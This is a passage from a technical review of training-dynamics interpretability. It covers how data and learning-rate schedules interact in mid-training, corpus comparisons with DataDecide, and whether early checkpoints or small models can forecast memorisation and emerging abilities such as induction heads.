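*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how consistently the same components appear in this model's circuits for a task, using eight checkpoints from the main stage and two from mid-training. For multiple-choice questions about colours, the measure was 0–15% for most of the main stage and rose to 30–33% in mid-training. For identifying the indirect object of a sentence, it fell from 19–26% to 7%. These checkpoints are consistent with two explanations, that the new data may have given the model more practice with multiple-choice questions or that the falling learning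 rate may have allowed an existing method to stabilise.

Ashoff and Rodu compared how the same model arranges word meanings at different checkpoints. The arrangement varied irregularly during the main stage and converged during mid-training. They connect the convergence with the falling learning rate, which is plausible, since the weights can hardly move once the rate is near zero. But the model was also being trained on more and more of the new data mixture as the rate fell. Comparing the three parallel mid-training runs doesn't separate the two explanations, because the runs share both the data and the schedule.

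The effects of data and training recipe are hard to separate because they depend on each other. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) shows this in more than 250 runs. In the main experiments, researchers trained a 630M-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed share of mathematical text. They varied when the mathematical text appeared and how the learning rate changed.

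When the learning rate fell throughout the continued training, the model predicted mathematical text better if that text came earlier, mixed with web text. When the learning rate stayed constant, the ranking reversed, and saving all the mathematical text for the end worked best.

As a rough calculation, suppose mathematical text makes up 10% of the continued training, and the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero. If all of this text comes in the last tenth of training, the average rate during that time is 5% of the peak. If the developer mixes it half and half with web text over the last fifth, the average is 10%. The model trains on the same mathematical text either way, but each token has about twice as much influence on the weights when the text is mixed. With a constant rate, this advantage disappears, and training on web text has more opportunity to weaken what the model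 learned from the mathematics.

It follows that there is no fixed share of a mid-training improvement that belongs to the data. Researchers can still measure both effects by starting four forked runs from the last checkpoint of the main stage. These are invented accuracies at the end of such runs:

| | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 40% | 43% |
| New data | 44% | 55% |

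Here the falling learning rate alone adds 3 points and the new data alone adds 4, but together they add 15. The remaining 8 points appear only when both change. An ordinary mid-training run provides only the bottom right figure and the score before the stage began.

The October study measured the final loss, not when any circuits or abilities emerged, so the size of such an interaction in interpretability results is unknown. In all 19 of its tests of when to start lowering the learning rate, the best results came from keeping the rate high after the new data arrived and lowering it only in the last 10–40% of the remaining training. A developer who did this would also make interpretation easier, because checkpoints saved after the new data arrived but before the decay began would show the effect of the data alone.

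### Changing the corpus and nothing else

DataDecide allows a much cleaner comparison of corpora than Amber and Crystal do. Its 1,050 models include three seeds for every corpus at each of 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters. Fixed rules set the batch size and learning rate from a model's size and training length, so models of the same size have the same recipe regardless of corpus.

Several of the corpora are variants of a single collection, Dolma 1.7. One omits code, another omits both code and mathematics, and a third omits Reddit posts. To find out whether code helps a model learn to follow references in a text, a researcher could compare when that ability appears in models trained on the full collection and in models trained without code. Three more corpora mix Dolma with another corpus, with Dolma making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the blend. If the ability appeared steadily earlier or later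 as Dolma's share increased, that would be better evidence of a data effect than one difference between two corpora.

For some corpora, the accuracy of 1B models varied across the three seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks. With three runs per corpus and a standard deviation of 2 points, two averages have to differ by about 4.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. At smaller sizes, the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the planned training, so they can help to date only early changes.

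Even this design leaves some ambiguity. As in the filtering experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, removing one kind of text also means adding more of the rest. A fixed recipe may also suit one corpus better than another. Every model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so results might not hold for the far longer runs that are now common. The models are also too small for many of the harder tasks in Liu and colleagues' study, so researchers can use DataDecide to test how the corpus affects simple abilities, but not how it affects the whole order in which abilities emerge.

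### A procedure for comparing families

1. Decide whether the claim concerns a date, an order or a mechanism. Similar behaviour in two families supports a claim about order, but a claim about a shared mechanism requires interventions in both.
2. List the differences in data, tokenizer, architecture, batch size, schedule, stages and precision, and mark those that could produce the result.
3. Match the models by size as closely as possible, and use checkpoints from before mid-training.
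4. Plot the result against both steps and tokens, and add loss per character on a common text where possible. If the answer changes with the axis, report that.
5. Use the same prompts and at least two onset rules for every model. Calculate agreement in order only from tasks that both models learned.
6. Compare the difference between families with the differences between sizes and seeds within a family, and count families as well as models.
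7. Before naming a cause, test it where it varies alone: DataDecide for the corpus, or forked runs for a change of stage. If no such test is possible, describe the result as a difference between the named families, without attributing it to one part of their training.

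## Can early checkpoints and small models predict later and larger ones?

Early checkpoints and small models predict some properties of later and larger ones, but researchers have nearly always shown this after the outcome was known. The few predictions made in advance mostly concern induction heads in very small models.

### Hindsight and forecasts

Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signals is retrospective, meaning that researchers already knew when an ability appeared and searched the earlier checkpoints for something that changed first. Such a search can easily find a coincidence. If each of 20 unrelated measures has a 10% chance of changing just before the ability appears, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. To make a forecast, a researcher has to fix the measure, the threshold and the predicted date before seeing the outcome.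 Testing the signal also requires runs in which the ability never appears, because a signal that occurs in those runs too is a false alarm.

Some parameter changes can be predicted from past data alone, but those predictions do not show which ability is about to appear. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Pythia's biases and normalisation parameters moved fairly predictably, but in the large weight matrices, only small, shifting groups of weights did.

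### Progress measures in modular addition

A progress measure is an internal quantity that changes gradually as a mechanism forms, before the model's behaviour changes. The best-known example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the count restarts at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The model trained repeatedly on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

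The team first worked out how the finished model adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles. For each possible answer c, it computes

cos(w(a + b − c))

for five different frequencies w, and adds up the results. All five waves peak together only at the right answer. This gave the team two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the circuit for addition improves.
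- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It rises as the model stops relying on memorised answers.

The model memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. The circuit was forming between passes 1,400 and 9,400, when excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and unseen pairs. Weight decay then removed the remaining memorised answers, and the loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly.

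The warning came thousands of passes before the sudden change, but only someone who knew the five frequencies could have seen it, and the team had found them by analysing the finished model. Nanda and colleagues also say that they cannot predict when the change will come.

There are good reasons to doubt that this case carries over to language-model pre-training. Grokking needs a model that can memorise its whole training set and then has time to replace what it memorised, but a Pythia model reads each text only once or twice. In the addition task, the delay disappeared with enough data, and grokking did not occur without weight decay or a similar constraint. A language model also has many mechanisms, and each would need its own analysis. According to Barez and colleagues, no study has shown that the quantitative results on grokking transfer to large-scale pre-training. Other evidence supports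 the more general idea that a mechanism can form before behaviour changes. For example, grammatical attention appears in BERT before its grammar scores rise.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) without knowing the mechanism in advance. It describes how freely the weights can vary near their current values without raising the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1), where λ is the LLC and c and m are constants. For a single weight w, a loss of w² gives a volume of 2ε^(1/2) and an LLC of 1/2, while a loss of w⁴ gives a volume of 2ε^(1/4) and an LLC of 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, these low-loss ranges are 0.02 and 0.2 wide. A lower LLC therefore means a flatter minimum, which researchers also interpret as a simpler model.

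Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages wherever the curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model that matched:

| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
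| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No change found |

The match is impressive because the LLC contains no information about attention heads, and other seeds gave similar stages. But the team drew the boundaries and found the matching changes after training had ended. A levelling-off in the LLC also marks the end of one stage but can't be used to tell what will change in the next. Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model has not reached during training, although the estimates were stable. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict such a transition in advance.

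### Which passages will a model memorise?

A developer may want to know whether a large model will memorise certain sensitive passages before training it. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested two ways to predict this with less compute: training a smaller model on the same data, or stopping the large model's training early and testing that checkpoint. As in the test of training order, a passage counted as memorised if the model reproduced 32 tokens of it exactly. They predicted that the fully trained large model would memorise whatever passages the smaller model or early checkpoint had memorised.

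Two numbers describe how good such a forecast is:

precision = passages memorised by both models / passages memorised by the cheaper model

recall = passages memorised by both models / passages memorised by the large model

Suppose the large model memorises 1,000 passages and the smaller one memorises 598, of which 554 are the same. Precision is then 93% (554 of 598) and recall is 55% (554 of 1,000). Pythia-1.4B achieved these scores as a predictor of the 12B model. Recall matters more here because the developer would train the full model believing that the 446 missed passages would not be memorised. A false alarm only leads the developer to drop or change a small trial run.

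The cost column below uses the standard estimate that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

| Predictor of the finished 12B model | Cost relative to the full 12B run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Pythia-410M, finished | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| Pythia-1.4B, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Pythia-6.9B, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
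| Pythia-12B, early checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Pythia-12B, middle checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-12B, late checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If a small model or early checkpoint has memorised a passage, the fully trained large model almost certainly will too, but the developer learns little from finding a passage that the smaller or earlier model hasn't memorised. To catch nine in ten of the memorised passages, the developer would have to complete most of the training run. An early draft of the paper reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of a coding error, so older summaries of this work may be too optimistic.

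With 58% of the compute, the finished 6.9B model had higher recall than the 12B checkpoint. The comparison is rough because it covers only text that the earliest checkpoint had already seen, but the study's general finding was similar. When at least a tenth of the full compute is available, the smallest model that uses all of it predicts best, while with very little compute a larger model trained briefly does better.

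The 12B model already existed, so this was not strictly a forecast, but the rule has no adjustable parts, which left little room for hindsight. A greater limitation is that only Pythia was suitable for the test, so the numbers may not hold for models trained on other data or with other recipes. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues call the method insufficient and describe later findings that make the problem harder. In one study, models absorbed text most readily 10–20% of the way through training. Because models also gradually forget earlier text, an early checkpoint can miss passages that the model memorises later and include some that it will forget.

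### Forecasting an ability that no current model has

If every available model performs at chance on a task, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way round this. They fine-tuned weak models, meaning that they trained them further on examples of the task, and found that the ability then appeared at an earlier point in pre-training. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They described accuracy as flat up to a threshold and rising after it:

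accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is its accuracy before the ability appears, and E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. A second formula, the "emergence law", describes how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

The team fitted the constants to many fine-tuned checkpoints, then extrapolated the curve to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. Suppose α is 1 and E, the loss below which a model begins to succeed, is 2.3 with 4,000 fine-tuning examples and 2.1 with 500. With five examples, the formula gives an E of 1.66, so a model that has not been fine-tuned should begin to succeed once its loss falls below that value.

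For the main test, the team fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3B model from OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, and checked the predictions against the 7B and 13B models. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss. By leaving out the later 3B checkpoints, the team also measured how far ahead the method worked:

| Task | Extra compute the forecast could span |
|---|---|
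| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

This is good evidence that weak checkpoints contain information about abilities they do not yet show. However, the test used known outcomes, and the team compared several versions of the law on the same four tasks. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though another that used less data succeeded.

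Snell and colleagues also made one real forecast. All three LLaMA 2 models, up to 70B parameters, almost always failed on APPS, a difficult programming test. The law predicted that the ability would appear at about 325B parameters, with a range from 250B to 500B. Meta did not release a LLaMA 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the forecast. The predicted threshold was 0.15 below the 70B model's loss, but reaching it would take a model more than four times as large. A prediction that is off by 0.1 in loss, which the team counts as a success, could therefore be far off in model size.

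A factor of four is also modest. OpenAI has predicted a larger model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but for abilities that the smaller models already had to some degree.

### Has anyone tested a forecast in advance on a public suite?

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, comes closest to such a prediction. Howe predicted that a previous-token head would form before the model could continue a repeated random sequence, and published the rules for testing this on two generations of OLMo before measuring either. The prediction held in both. In OLMo 2, for example, the model had the head but not the ability after 1 billion tokens, and had both by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion.

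This test covers only the order in which previous-token heads and induction appear, which is unsurprising because induction normally depends on those heads. In five series of Pythia checkpoints, copying appeared in the same interval, ending at 2.1 billion tokens, so those checkpoints cannot show whether copying appears earlier in runs where the previous-token head does. PolyPythias has ten runs per configuration, although Howe argues that public suites have only one. Its checkpoints are probably too far apart to separate the runs, because in Howe's experiments the latest run acquired the ability after 1.31 times as many steps as the earliest, while Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 differ by a factor of almost two.

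To test whether early signals can predict when a behaviour will appear, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using the same settings but different seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In the median run, the previous-token score passed its threshold 975 steps before induction appeared, and the timings of the two events had a rank correlation of 0.977 across runs. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

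Howe then fixed the forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the signal, before training new models to test it. The forecast was right in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. Six runs in which induction could not form produced no false alarms. This is the only forecast described here that others could have checked against a date.

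The prediction failed in two further experiments. In the first, halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between the signal and the ability. Howe then replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that induction appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the signal. This was right in all five runs at a new learning rate, although five successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. The ratio is also less precise, since a signal at step 5,000 gives a range from step 5,550 to step 6,800, about four times as wide as before. In the second experiment, which used another language where previous-token heads were useful for a different purpose, the signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs without induction. Also requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour removed these false alarms.

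Changes in the training data can also make a forecast wrong. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes models that trained briefly on synthetic data before ordinary text. Most abilities that depend on context tended to appear earlier, but pattern completion did not. No model had learned to copy after 5,000 steps, possibly because the text differed from Pythia's. The sample was small, but a forecast calibrated on Pythia would have been wrong about copying.

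### Do results from public models apply to leading ones?

The largest dense series of public checkpoints come from models with tens of billions of parameters, such as OLMo 3 32B, K2 65B and Apertus 70B. Most interpretability studies use far smaller models. Many abilities that matter in current models are absent or barely present in these smaller ones, so the studies can't show when those abilities emerge. For instance, Pythia-1.4B stayed at chance on the labelling task that OLMo 2 7B learned. The leading closed models have no public checkpoints, so outsiders can't check whether a result carries over to them.

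In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), a team tested nine pre-training checkpoints of its own 30B mixture-of-experts model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that involves fixing real software bugs. Models kept the same ranking after they were all lightly fine-tuned in the same way. This suggests that pre-training checkpoints can provide some information about the models people eventually use, which all go through further training.

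Small models may be informative about larger ones because some regularities hold across a wide range of sizes. Tigges and colleagues found similar circuits in models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for the onset of induction heads fits models from 50M to 7B, and repeating six of their settings with three seeds each changed the onset very little. Snell and colleagues found that OpenLLaMA models of different sizes performed similarly at the same pre-training loss, even after fine-tuning.

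However, researchers choose tasks that small models can do, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge about their four tasks, and model size may matter least for such tasks. On harder tasks, a larger model may use a method that a smaller model cannot. Some differences are already visible within Pythia. In the larger models, induction heads contribute less to learning from examples in the prompt, and function-vector heads contribute most. The 12B model also memorises many passages that no smaller model does.

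A small model is a reasonable guide to mechanisms that the task more or less requires, such as the two steps of induction, but it predicts the full range of what a larger model will learn poorly. For example, small models have low recall when used to predict what a larger model will memorise.

Howe names two further obstacles to forecasting in leading models. Researchers know the precursor of induction, but they don't know the precursors of most abilities that would worry a developer. Developers also train only one run at the largest size, so they can't count false alarms in comparable runs that lack the ability. A developer could still test whether results transfer to its models, and it wouldn't have to release any weights. Outside researchers would publish predictions based on public checkpoints, and the developer would measure the same quantities in its private checkpoints and report the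 results.
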